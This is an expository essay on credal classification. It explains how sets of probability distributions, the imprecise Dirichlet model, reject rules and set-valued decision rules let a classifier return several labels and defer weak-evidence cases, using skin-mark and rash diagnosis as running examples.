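# Credal classification: returning sets of labels so that a system defers when the evidence is too weak

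## Why a classifier might return more than one label

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin mark. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one. Credal classification is a family of methods that use a set of probability distributions instead of one. When every distribution in the set favours the same label, a credal classifier returns that label. When the distributions favour different labels, it returns several, which researchers call an indeterminate answer, and the system using the classifier can then hold back or ask a person. The idea comes from philosophy and statistics, and machine-learning researchers still build on it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses such sets to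 make cautious decisions, particularly where data are scarce or conditions have changed since training.

### Two ways to arrive at fifty-fifty

Suppose a clinic uses a classifier to sort photographs of skin marks. One photograph closely resembles a thousand earlier ones, and biopsies found 500 of those marks benign and 500 malignant. Another photograph resembles nothing in the clinic's records. An ordinary classifier can report 50% benign and 50% malignant for both, even though the first estimate is based on a thousand similar cases and the second only on the lack of any reason to prefer one label. A doctor who sees only the percentages cannot tell the two cases apart.

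The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One is fair and came up heads in about half of a hundred tosses. The other has an unknown bias, and nobody has seen it tossed. The balance of evidence is the same for both, since nothing favours heads over tails, but the weight of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, is much greater for the first coin.

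Doubt about the familiar mark is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, while doubt about the unfamiliar mark is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about a coin toss, but a dictionary would resolve only the doubt about the word.

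The usual definition adds that more data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. This is a useful first approximation, but whether more data helps depends on which data is added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden fact fixes the labels in another region. More examples from the first region would not reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single observation from the second would remove it entirely. The unfamiliar skin mark may be a similar case, in which another million photographs of familiar marks could leave the clinic just as uncertain about it.

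The boundary also depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The familiar marks are therefore "random" only relative to what a photograph shows, and a tissue sample might sort them perfectly. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) accordingly call the split a modelling convention in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, goes further and concludes that nobody can split the two exactly, partly because scores designed to detect one kind of uncertainty detect the other about as well. The two words are still good names for two reasons to be unsure, but expecting a clean measurement of each would be a mistake.

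### From one probability to a set

A Bayesian classifier starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents its assumptions before it has any data. In the simplest version, the prior acts like one imaginary past case. If that case is split evenly between the labels, the prior probability of "malignant" is 0.5. If the clinic then finds records of four similar marks, three of them malignant, combining the prior with these data gives a posterior probability of "malignant" of (3 + 0.5)/(4 + 1) = 0.7.

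Nothing in the records dictates an even split of the imaginary case. Suppose the program therefore allows every split, from wholly benign to wholly malignant. The probability of "malignant" then runs from 3/5 to 4/5, and every value in between belongs to a distribution that the evidence has not ruled out. Together these distributions form a credal set: a closed convex set of probability distributions, which means that it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. The smallest probability that any member gives to an event is the event's lower probability, here 0.6, and the largest is its upper probability, here 0.8. The recipe is a two-label instance of the imprecise Dirichlet model, the standard way to start such a classifier near ignorance, which de Campos, Antonucci and Corani (2010), in *Classification with Imprecise Probability*, set out in their tutorial. Applied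 to the clinic, it gives these figures for "malignant":

| Similar past cases | Malignant among them | Single posterior | Lower probability | Upper probability | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | both |
| 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | malignant |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | both |
| 1,000 | 510 | 0.51 | 0.5095 | 0.5105 | malignant |

The two photographs have the same single posterior but different intervals. The classifier still returns both labels for each photograph, because an exact tie leaves both labels in place however many cases lie behind it. If ten more of the thousand marks had been malignant, the classifier would return "malignant" alone, although that answer would be wrong almost half the time. A credal classifier tests whether the evidence is strong enough to rank the labels, so a system that needs to limit errors has to check separately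 whether the top label is likely to be correct.

Credal sets can come from several models' predictions instead of from priors. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes sets containing all the weighted averages of such predictions. If three models give "malignant" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, its lower and upper probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged. Deep ensembles, which are groups of neural networks trained separately on the same task, already produce the predictions needed.

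Defenders of a single distribution can reasonably reply that a Bayesian model does distinguish the two photographs, because it would respond differently to new evidence. One more malignant case moves the unfamiliar mark from 0.5 to 0.75, but the familiar one only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses this property as resiliency, and objects that it still gives no reason to prefer a bet on the well-tested coin, because the expected value of a bet uses only the probability. With a credal set, someone who knows nothing about the coin can decline to bet on either side. The same entry warts against reading the width of the interval as a measure of how much evidence there is, since two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave it wide. For a classifier, the case for sets seems to need only the modest claim that averaging removes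 this knowledge from the probability used to make the decision, even though the Bayesian model may still contain it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin known to be fair and a coin about which every bias is equally probable, where the averaged prediction is 1/2 for both.

Credal classification grew out of a long argument about whether rational belief must always be expressed as an exact number. John Maynard Keynes doubted it in 1921. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who named credal sets, developed a full theory from 1974 onwards, above all in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi held that people can decline to name a number because they clearly judge that the evidence does not warrant one, rather than because they are unsure what they believe. Peter Walley developed these ideas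 into a general theory of statistics in a 1991 book, whose title helped establish the term "imprecise probability", and proposed the imprecise Dirichlet model in 1996. Marco Zaffalon applied this work to classification. De Campos and colleagues credit Zaffalon's 2001 paper with an exact procedure for deciding which labels a credal version of naive Bayes, a simple and popular classifier, should return.

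### Chow's reject rule

Decades earlier, engineers had a simpler way to handle hard cases, which was to let the machine reject them. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for machines that read characters on business documents such as cheques (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Chow assigned a cost to every kind of misreading and a smaller one to rejection, then derived the decision rule with the lowest expected cost. In the rule's modern form, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states for any number of labels, the classifier answers only if its top probability exceeds 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

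Let an error cost 10, a review 1 and a correct answer nothing. If the top label has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − p). At p = 0.95 that is 0.5, cheaper than a review. At p = 0.8 it is 2, and the case should go to review. The two options cost the same at p = 0.9, which is 1 − 1/10. Both of the clinic's photographs, at 0.5, have an expected cost of 5 and go to the doctor, so Chow's rule handles them perfectly well without any credal set. (The sum assumes a reviewer who never errs. If the doctor is wrong in 5% of cases, a review really costs 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.85.)

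The rule can fail when the classifier reports a high probability without good grounds. Suppose it reports 0.95 when the true figure is 0.7. The rule answers the case because the expected cost appears to be 0.5, but the real expected cost is 3, three times that of a review. Small errors in the probability are often harmless, because the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold at 0.8, where 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An error that moves the probability across the threshold changes the decision, and the rule cannot detect it. The rule's guarantee depends on the assumption in Chow's paper that the designer knows the noise statistics. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and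 rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

De Campos and colleagues trained naive Bayes to recognise textures such as carpet and wood in a collection of 4,500 images with 24 classes. It was right 92% of the time. For 5% of the images, the most probable class depended on which prior the program started from, and its accuracy on those was 56%. It still gave its predicted class a probability above 90% for half of them, so Chow's rule, with the costs above, would answer that half without review. De Campos and colleagues add that the share of cases a reject rule withholds hardly depends on the size of the training set. A rule that detected weak evidence would be expected to withhold fewer cases as the training set grew.

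Part of the problem is that naive Bayes treats features as independent when they are not, which tends to push its probabilities towards extremes. A better calibrated model, whose probabilities more closely match the observed frequencies, would give Chow's rule better inputs. But calibration is an average over past cases, so even a well calibrated model may give unreliable probabilities for a photograph unlike any of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that most reject options use only the class probabilities and therefore capture mainly aleatoric uncertainty.

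### A short list, a refusal and a referral

Chow's rule returns either a single label or no label. A credal classifier can also return a short list. If the clinic's program distinguishes twenty skin conditions and returns two, the doctor learns that each of the other eighteen was worse than some other condition under every distribution in the set. If there are only two possible labels, a list of both excludes nothing and is no more useful than returning no label.

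The meaning of a list of labels depends on the method that produced it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe classifiers that return an empty set when an input lies too far from the training data, and several labels when it lies where known classes overlap. Several labels from these classifiers indicate aleatoric uncertainty. The same list from a credal classifier indicates that the evidence is too weak to rank the labels, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty. Lists have a third meaning in conformal prediction, which builds them to contain the true label at a chosen rate.

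A system that returns a list of labels abstains, meaning that it withholds a single answer. It defers only if it also hands the case to a person or another system. A spam filter that leaves a doubtful email in the inbox without sending it for review only abstains, while the clinic's program defers when it sends a photograph to a dermatologist. Gillis and Trappenberg give the usual argument for reporting doubt: people may not question a confident wrong answer, but visible uncertainty lets them step in before anyone acts. This helps only if the person can add something. A dermatologist who sees only the same photograph of the familiar mark may do no better than the program, but one who can order a biopsy will. If the patient would need the same biopsy under either label, the program could order it without deferring.

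### When the data change

So far we have assumed that the clinic's future cases resemble its past ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The inputs may change, as when the clinic buys a new camera. The label frequencies may change, as when a screening campaign brings in many healthy people and malignant marks become rarer. The relation between input and label may change, so that marks that look the same turn out malignant more often than they used to. Or a class that was absent from training may appear, such as a disease new to the region.

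These changes affect a credal classifier to different degrees. A new camera may produce images unlike any on record, and a well-built credal set ought to widen for them. If the relation between appearance and disease changes, the photographs still look familiar, and the thousand old cases still support a narrow interval that is now in the wrong place. With a new disease, every label the program could return is wrong, so a longer list helps only if somebody reads it as a warning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman similarly note that if someone may swap a coin between tosses, or the coin may suddenly have a third outcome, assessing uncertainty itself becomes difficult, if not impossible.

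A credal set can indicate weak evidence in a way that a single probability cannot, though it does not reveal every source of error. Its usefulness in the clinic depends on whether indeterminate answers identify the cases a system should not decide alone, and on the drawbacks of returning such answers.

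## Priors that start near ignorance, and when they can learn

The clinic's intervals came from one imaginary past case, which the program could split between "benign" and "malignant" in any proportion. An even split would have been simpler. It gives every label the same probability before any data arrive, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Much of the argument for using a set of priors instead rests on the claim that a uniform prior is not neutral, even though it looks neutral.

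### Indifference is not ignorance

De Campos and colleagues illustrate the claim with a bag of red and blue marbles from which nobody has drawn. A uniform prior gives each colour a probability of 0.5, so someone with that prior should pay up to 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next marble is blue, and the same for a ticket on red. Those prices would suit someone who had counted equal numbers of each colour, but someone who knows nothing about the bag can refuse to pay anything for either ticket. An event's lower probability is the highest price, in dollars, that a person will pay for such a ticket, so here it can be 0 for both colours.

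A uniform prior also depends on how the possibilities are listed. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, uses an example from Walley in which six marbles are drawn from a bag: blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. Laplace's version of the uniform prior adds one imaginary marble of each listed colour. With the same six draws, the probability that the next marble is red is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 0.25 if the list is "red" and "not red", 2/9 (about 0.22) if it is red, blue and green, and 2/16 = 0.125 if it has ten colours. Similarly, replacing "benign" with five named benign conditions would cut the prior probability of "malignant" from 1/2 to 1/6 without any new evidence about malignancy.

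A uniform prior satisfies the symmetry principle, which holds that a model should treat all outcomes alike because an ignorant person has no reason to favour one over another. But it violates the embedding principle, which holds that the probability of an event should not depend on the list of possibilities in which it appears. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, cite Walley's proof that only one coherent model, the vacuous model, satisfies both principles. A model is coherent, roughly, if the bets it recommends cannot add up to a guaranteed loss. The vacuous model gives every event that is neither impossible nor certain a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

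Symmetry and the embedding principle together force red to have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Suppose its lower probability were 0.1, and "not red" were split into nineteen colours. The embedding principle keeps red at 0.1, and symmetry then gives each of the other nineteen colours at least 0.1 as well. The twenty outcomes exclude one another, so their total probability would be at least 2, which is impossible. Any lower probability above 0 fails in the same way once there are enough colours. When the nineteen colours are merged back into "not red", symmetry gives it a lower probability of 0 too, so the upper probability of red must be 1.

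Walley also proved that vacuous prior beliefs, which represent complete ignorance, stay vacuous after any amount of data. For example, the set of all priors includes one that assigns probability 1 to the bag being 99.9999% red. A thousand blue marbles in a row would not change this prior, because it gives every other composition probability zero. The set also includes priors still closer to "all red" and others equally close to "no red", so the interval for the probability that the next marble is red stays at 0 to 1.

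Walley's solution was a near-ignorance prior, a set of priors that is vacuous for some questions about the bag, including the colour of the next marble, but not for all of them.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The clinic's recipe was the simplest case of a near-ignorance prior for counts, the imprecise Dirichlet model, or IDM. The model's building block is the Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over the possible compositions of the bag. A total weight s and a share t for each label, with the shares adding up to 1, determine the distribution completely. If θ1, ..., θk are the true proportions of the k labels, its density is proportional to

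θ1^(s·t1 − 1) × ... × θk^(s·tk − 1).

After N cases, n of them with a given label, the probability that the next case has that label is (n + s·t)/(N + s). There are now s imaginary cases instead of the clinic's one, and a fraction t of them carry the label. The IDM fixes s and admits every possible set of shares. As t runs from 0 to 1, the probability runs from

n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s).

With no data, the interval is 0 to 1 for every label, so the model satisfies both principles. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, so for Walley's six marbles with s = 2, the interval for red is 1/8 to 3/8 whether the list has two colours or ten.

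Suppose a program has data on eight similar cases, of which four are labelled A, three B and one C, and s is 2. The table also gives the intervals for 24 cases in the same proportions.

| Label | Count among 8 | Interval | Count among 24 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 12 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 9 | 0.35 to 0.42 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3 | 0.12 to 0.19 |

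The width, s/(N + s), falls from 0.2 with eight cases to about 0.08 with 24, and this changes the answer. With eight cases, a prior that puts both imaginary cases on B makes B more probable than A, by 5 to 4, while other priors favour A. With 24 cases, A beats B even under the prior most favourable to B, by 12 to 11. In this model, one label beats another under every prior if it leads by more than s cases, however large the total. This is why the clinic's program returned "malignant" on a split of 510 to 490.

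The IDM starts only near ignorance because it makes assumptions about the bag. For s = 2, every prior in the set gives a probability of at most 1/6 to drawing red and then blue. Someone ignorant about everything would have to allow for 1/4, the probability for a bag known to be half red and half blue. All the priors favour repetition, so after a single red marble, each gives red a probability of at least 1/3 on the next draw. The model can learn from data because its priors already assume that the future will resemble the past.

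### How heavy the prior should be

Bernard describes s as the number of real cases needed to halve the initial width. Both extremes are useless. As s approaches 0, one red marble is enough to make red practically certain, and as s grows without limit, the set comes to include every prior and the model never learns anything.

Most arguments for a value of s between 1 and 2 are based on making the set just large enough to contain the answers of other respectable methods. One compares the IDM with significance tests. Suppose a process has succeeded eight times and failed twice, and the hypothesis is that its chance of success is at most 1/2. Standard tests give p-values from 11/1024 to 56/1024, or about 0.011 to 0.055, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and whether the observed result itself counts as extreme. With s = 1, those two numbers are exactly the lower and upper probabilities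 of the hypothesis. The argument for s = 2 comes from estimating the average of a quantity with many possible values. The set contains a uniform distribution for that average only if s is at least 2.

An obvious objection is that s is also a prior choice, made before seeing the data, and can change the answer. With s = 4, the 24 cases above would no longer decide between A and B, because B could reach 13 against A's 12. The reasoning about other methods doesn't remove the choice, since someone must first decide which methods are respectable. Laplace's prior fits inside the set only if s is at least the number of labels, so a hundred labels would require at least a hundred imaginary cases. Bernard rejects that prior as unreasonable for long lists of labels and calls the choice of s "not settled yet". Quaeghebeur and de Cooman (2005), in *Imprecise probability models for inference in exponential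 families*, extend the IDM to measurements and other kinds of data, and concede that the corresponding number is partly arbitrary.

This objection seems real but manageable. A designer has to defend one number instead of a whole prior, and can run the program with both s = 1 and s = 2 to see which answers change. The interval for the smaller value always lies inside the interval for the larger one. The effect of s on the prediction of the next label fades as cases accumulate.

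The prior's influence fades more slowly for some other questions. Suppose a hundred cases include no malignant mark, and a doctor asks whether the true rate exceeds one in a thousand. With s = 1, the probability that it does still ranges from 0 to about 0.905, because a hundred clean cases are compatible with a rate of zero and with a rate well above one in a thousand. Bernard uses examples like this to argue against the common claim that a large sample makes the prior irrelevant.

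### When observations can be wrong

The IDM assumes that all past labels are observed without error. Piatti and colleagues argue that this is rarely true, and that dropping the assumption has drastic effects. They distinguish latent variables, which nobody can observe directly, from manifest variables, which provide evidence about them. For example, a patient's health is latent, and a medical test result is manifest.

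Their theorem concerns any quantity that varies continuously with the true proportions, such as the share of a population that is ill. The set of priors is initially vacuous about this quantity, so the upper expectation equals the quantity's maximum. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given true proportions. If it is above zero wherever the quantity reaches its maximum, and continuous nearby, the upper expectation after seeing the data still equals the maximum. The same holds for the lower expectation and the minimum. If the likelihood is positive and continuous everywhere, beliefs about any such quantity that were vacuous before the data remain vacuous afterwards.

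The proof uses the most extreme priors in the set. A set that is vacuous about the share of ill people contains a sequence of priors whose expected share approaches 1, and these priors must put nearly all their weight on populations in which almost everyone is ill. Even if the data count heavily against such populations, the likelihood there is above zero, so the data can reduce their weight relative to other populations only by some finite factor. A prior further along the sequence puts so little weight on other populations that this factor makes almost no difference.

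Suppose a test misses 1% of ill people, and a hundred people all test negative. If everyone in the population were ill, this result would have a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^−200. A prior that puts all but 10^−300 of its weight on such populations would still favour them by at least 10^100 to 1 after these results. The IDM contains such priors because t can be arbitrarily close to 1.

In general, if a share θ of the population is ill, a person drawn at random tests positive with probability (1 − b)θ + a(1 − θ), where a is the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. If both rates are above zero, this probability is strictly between 0 and 1 for every θ, so the likelihood of any series of results is positive. The theorem therefore applies, and the lower and upper probabilities that the next person is ill stay at 0 and 1 however many people take the test, even if the error rates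 are one in a billion.

Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005) had already proved this for the IDM in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*. They explain that someone convinced that almost everyone is ill will attribute a negative result to a faulty test. That person would have to change their mind only if they saw a result that an ill person could never produce.

Their smallest example has two observations, both of the same category, and s = 2. Translated to the clinic, the program has two records of similar marks, both labelled "malignant". If labels are never wrong, the probability that the next such mark is malignant runs from 0.5 to 1. If they can be wrong at all, it runs from 0 to 1. Working out the formula for a 1% error rate in both directions shows where the low values come from:

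| Prior share of "malignant" (t) | Probability if labels are never wrong | Probability if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.482 |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.380 |
| 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.124 |
| 0.000001 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

A prior that gives malignancy a 1% probability ends up almost where it would have with perfect labels. Only priors that treat malignancy as nearly impossible bring its lower probability to zero, and with more data a prior must be even more extreme to do this. In a second example from Piatti and colleagues, with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, the upper probability of one category is 1. It appears to be about 0.34 when they plot it against the whole range of priors, and the climb to 1 is visible only when they enlarge the stretch between t = 0.99999 and t = 1.

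The theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary IDM because error-free observation makes some likelihoods exactly zero. A single benign mark rules out a population in which every mark is malignant, so the most extreme priors must change. The 2009 paper shows that even with imperfect observation, the IDM can raise a category's lower probability above 0 after one observation that could have come only from that category. A positive result from a biopsy that sometimes misses cancer but never reports it falsely is such an observation. The predictions remain vacuous, however, when the 2005 paper puts a continuous distribution over possible error rates.

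### What this means for training labels

The labels used to train a classifier are usually imperfect observations of this kind, since doctors misread slides and paid annotators mislabel photographs. If a designer models those errors explicitly and starts from near-ignorance about the true labels, then by the theorem every label remains possible for every input. Designers usually treat the recorded labels as true instead. The program then learns, but it learns to predict the next recorded label, which may differ from the true one.

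When labels contain errors, the recorded share of a label can differ a good deal from the true share. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar marks have the label "malignant", and labels are wrong 5% of the time in each direction. The true share that would produce such records is (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90, or about 0.056. With s = 1 the IDM gives 0.0999 to 0.1009, a narrow interval around the wrong number. More records labelled in the same way would narrow the interval without moving it towards the truth.

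Whether labelling errors change the returned label depends on their pattern. With two labels and equal error rates below one half, the more common true label is also the more common recorded one, given enough records. This may partly explain why the IDM works in applications where the theory suggests it should not. Unequal error rates can make the less common label appear more common. If labellers miss 30% of malignant marks and wrongly flag 1% of benign ones, a group of marks that is 60% malignant will be recorded as about 42% malignant. With a large enough sample, the program would then return "benign" alone.

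Piatti and colleagues consider repairs that shift attention to the recorded labels while keeping near-ignorance. One spreads the priors only over the range from a to 1 − b, where the share of positive tests must lie. The interval for the next test result then stays at the two ends of that range, for the same reason as before. Another applies the ordinary IDM to the recorded labels and corrects for errors afterwards, which can produce negative probabilities. In an example from the 2005 paper, none of ten observations falls in the first category, the error rate is 20% and s is 2. The corrected upper probability of that category is about −0.06. The remaining option is the common practice of ignoring errors. In the 2009 paper, Piatti and colleagues grant that this practice has given useful results, and they describe the conflict between theory and practice as an open problem.

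### Giving up some ignorance

A more promising repair is to remove the extreme priors. Piatti and colleagues suggest admitting only priors that lie at least some minimum distance from certainty, and they mention preliminary experiments in which this immediately restored learning. The minimum can be as small as one likes, but its size matters when data are scarce. For the two marks labelled "malignant", a minimum of t = 0.01 gives a lower probability of 0.48, and a minimum of 0.0001 gives 0.12. The designer has therefore replaced one arbitrary number with another. Piatti and colleagues see justifying the set of priors as the main difficulty, and hope that somebody will find principles from which a suitable set follows naturally.

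De Campos and colleagues use a set of this kind because extreme priors also make the naive credal classifier needlessly indecisive. They mix the IDM with a uniform prior. If the uniform part has a weight of 0.05 and there are two labels, each prior share t runs from 0.025 to 0.975 instead of from 0 to 1. For the two marks with 1% label errors, this gives an interval from about 0.50 to 0.99, so the classifier can learn again. However, the mixture violates the embedding principle. With twenty labels, the lower limit on t drops from 0.025 to 0.0025, so the answer again depends on how somebody drew up the list. That seems a fair trade when the list of labels is fixed, but a worse one when the categories are open to dispute.

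Benavoli and Zaffalon (2011), in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors*, asked whether the conflict with imperfect observation is universal. For a family of common statistical models with one unknown parameter, they proved that near-ignorance about the average and learning can coexist under imperfect observation only if the average can be any real number. An unknown average with normally distributed errors meets this condition. The set can include priors centred arbitrarily far away, provided they are weak enough that their influence on the result stays bounded. A proportion does not meet the condition, because a prior can concentrate arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Averages of counts have a lower limit but no upper one, so the upper expectation can change with the data while the lower expectation stays at zero. The result is reassuring for measurement, but the conflict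 remains for classifiers because their output is a set of proportions.

In *Comments on "Imprecise probability models for learning multinomial distributions from data"*, Zaffalon and Corani (2014) discuss models by Andrés Masegosa and Serafín Moral that express very weak prior beliefs, and how these models perform in classification experiments.

### Flexible networks

The theorem does not prove that a near-ignorant neural network can never learn, because a network does not meet its conditions. A network computes a function from photographs to probabilities, so a prior over its weights amounts to a prior over such functions. The theorem concerns a fixed list of proportions instead. Even the more general version in the appendix of the 2009 paper requires the likelihood to have a positive lower bound wherever the quantity of interest is close enough to its maximum. For a network, the natural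 quantity is the probability of "malignant" for a new photograph. Some functions bring that probability close to 1 but fit the training labels so badly that their likelihood is arbitrarily close to zero, so no such bound exists.

A separate argument from Bayes' rule leads to a similar conclusion, although this is an inference and not a result that Piatti and colleagues state. Suppose two functions give identical probabilities for every training photograph, but for a new kind of mark the first gives "malignant" a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.01. Training then leaves the odds between the two functions at their prior value, however many photographs are used and even if every label is correct. If the set of priors includes one concentrated on each function, the interval for the new mark runs from 0.01 to 0.99 both before and after training. Adding pairs of functions that disagree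 even more widely makes the answer vacuous.

Benavoli and Zaffalon describe a simpler case in which too large a set of priors prevents learning even when observations are perfect. If the priors for an unknown average can be both narrow and centered far from the data, the estimate of that average stays vacuous after any number of measurements.

The network problem is in one respect harder than the medical one, because the training data give no reason to discard either prior. In the medical problem, the prior under which almost everyone was expected to be ill gave the hundred negative tests a probability of about 10^−200, and a designer willing to depart from the plain IDM could discard priors that predicted the data so badly. The two network priors would both survive this filter because they predict the training labels equally well. An assumption about which functions are plausible could separate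 them, as could a label for the new kind of mark. Suppose every prior gives the first function a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 and the second the rest. The interval for the probability that the new mark is malignant is then 0.11 to 0.89, and it stays there throughout training on familiar photographs. One correctly labelled malignant example of the new kind moves it to between 0.91 and 0.99.

A mark unlike anything in the records should get a very wide interval. But a sufficiently flexible network can represent many functions that fit all the training photographs and still disagree about one that is nearly identical to them. To learn anything about new inputs, the designer has to limit how quickly the predicted probability can change between similar photographs. If the probability of "malignant" is 0.7 for a well-documented photograph and can change by at most 0.1 per unit of distance on some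 similarity scale, then two units away it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. This limit works much like s in the IDM, and the choice matters most far from the training data, where there is least evidence to check it. Credal Bayesian neural networks built from a few broad priors can avoid vacuous answers in a different way, because each prior averages over many of the functions that disagree. The width of their intervals then depends on which priors the designer picked.

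## Choosing which labels to return, and scoring the result

A credal set can contain infinitely many distributions, and a classifier needs a rule for turning them into an answer. The examples so far have used dominance, which removes a label if another label is more probable under every distribution in the set. Researchers also use other rules, and with three or more labels these can give different answers for the same credal set.

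Suppose the clinic also sorts photographs of rashes into eczema, psoriasis and ringworm, using two models. For one rash, the first model gives probabilities of 0.62 for eczema, 0.10 for psoriasis and 0.28 for ringworm. The second gives 0.10, 0.62 and 0.28, in the same order. The credal set contains both distributions and all their weighted averages. Across the set, the probabilities of eczema and psoriasis each range from 0.10 to 0.62 and always add up to 0.72, while the probability of ringworm stays at 0.28.

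### Four rules, three answers

Interval dominance uses only lower and upper probabilities. It removes any label whose upper probability is below another label's lower probability. The highest lower probability here is ringworm's 0.28, and no upper probability is below that, so all three labels stay.

The dominance rule, usually called maximality, compares labels within each distribution. Here it also keeps all three labels, because none ranks above another under both models. The first model ranks eczema highest, then ringworm, then psoriasis, and the second reverses that order.

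E-admissibility keeps a label only if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest probability, ties included. Ringworm fails this test because eczema and psoriasis share 0.72, so one of them always has at least 0.36, which is more than ringworm has. The classifier therefore returns "eczema or psoriasis".

Gamma-maximin picks the label with the highest lower probability, which is a label's lowest probability across the distributions in the set. Here that label is ringworm, although it is not the most probable label under any of those distributions.

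Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares these rules and gives an argument that counts against ringworm. Choosing between eczema and psoriasis by coin toss is right with probability 0.36 under every distribution in the set, compared with 0.28 for ringworm. Maximality does not account for this because it compares labels only in pairs. The coin toss also has a better worst case than ringworm, so gamma-maximin would drop ringworm too if random choices were allowed.

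Every E-admissible label is also maximal, and every maximal label survives interval dominance. With two labels, these three rules always agree. They also agree in the plain imprecise Dirichlet model for any number of labels, because a single prior can put all s imaginary cases on one label. For the earlier counts of 4, 3 and 1 with s = 2, all three rules return A and B, since C can reach at most 3, which is below A's minimum of 4. For 12, 9 and 3, they return A alone. Gamma-maximin returns A both times, so its answer does not reflect the stronger evidence.

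Interval dominance and maximality differ when probabilities rise and fall together. If two models give (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and (0.38, 0.28, 0.34), eczema leads psoriasis by 0.10 under every distribution in the set, and maximality returns eczema alone. Interval dominance also keeps psoriasis, because its upper probability of 0.40 is above eczema's lower probability of 0.38. How often the rules differ depends on the classifier. Ma and Denœux (2019), in *Making Set-Valued Predictions in Evidential Classification*, compared them on a data set of 625 cases, and both returned a single label for 97.44% of the cases. The rules probably agreed because the classifier spreads its leftover weight over all labels at once, much as the IDM does.

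### Computing the answer, and using it to defer

When a credal set is given as a list of constraints, finding a lower or upper probability means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. In *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) halved the work for maximality by first sorting the options under one distribution from the set. This helps because an option cannot dominate another that ranks above it under that distribution. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021) give the corresponding figure for gamma-maximin in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, and Troffaes gives the one for E-admissibility.

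| Rule | Answer for the rash | Linear programs for k labels | For 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | all three | 2k − 1 | 19 |
| Maximality | all three | at most k(k − 1)/2 | 45 |
| E-admissibility | eczema, psoriasis | k, with more constraints each | 10 |
| Gamma-maximin | ringworm | k | 10 |

If the set consists of the weighted averages of several models' predictions, three of the rules need no linear programs, because the extreme values always occur at one of the models. E-admissibility still needs them. *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* (Nguyen, 2024) gives an example with 100 models, half of which predict (0.6, 0.4, 0) and half (0, 0.4, 0.6). No model ranks the middle label first, but their average, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), does. A program that checked only the individual models would wrongly remove that label.

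A rule is useful for deferral if it returns fewer labels as the credal set shrinks. Troffaes notes that interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility do this, while gamma-maximin usually returns one option however large the credal set is. Interval dominance can refer a case to a doctor even when every distribution favours the same label, as with the 0.50 and 0.38 above. Maximality and E-admissibility always refer the same cases as each other. If only one label is E-admissible, every distribution ranks it first, so it dominates all the others and is also the only maximal label. Choosing between these two rules therefore changes only which labels the doctor sees in a referred case.

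Maximality seems the safer choice for that list. The E-admissible answer for the rash leaves out ringworm, which has a probability of 0.28 under every distribution in the set. Ringworm is a poor single guess, but a doctor who took "eczema or psoriasis" to mean "not ringworm" would be wrong in 28% of such cases. None of the four rules guarantees that the list will contain the true label at any particular rate.

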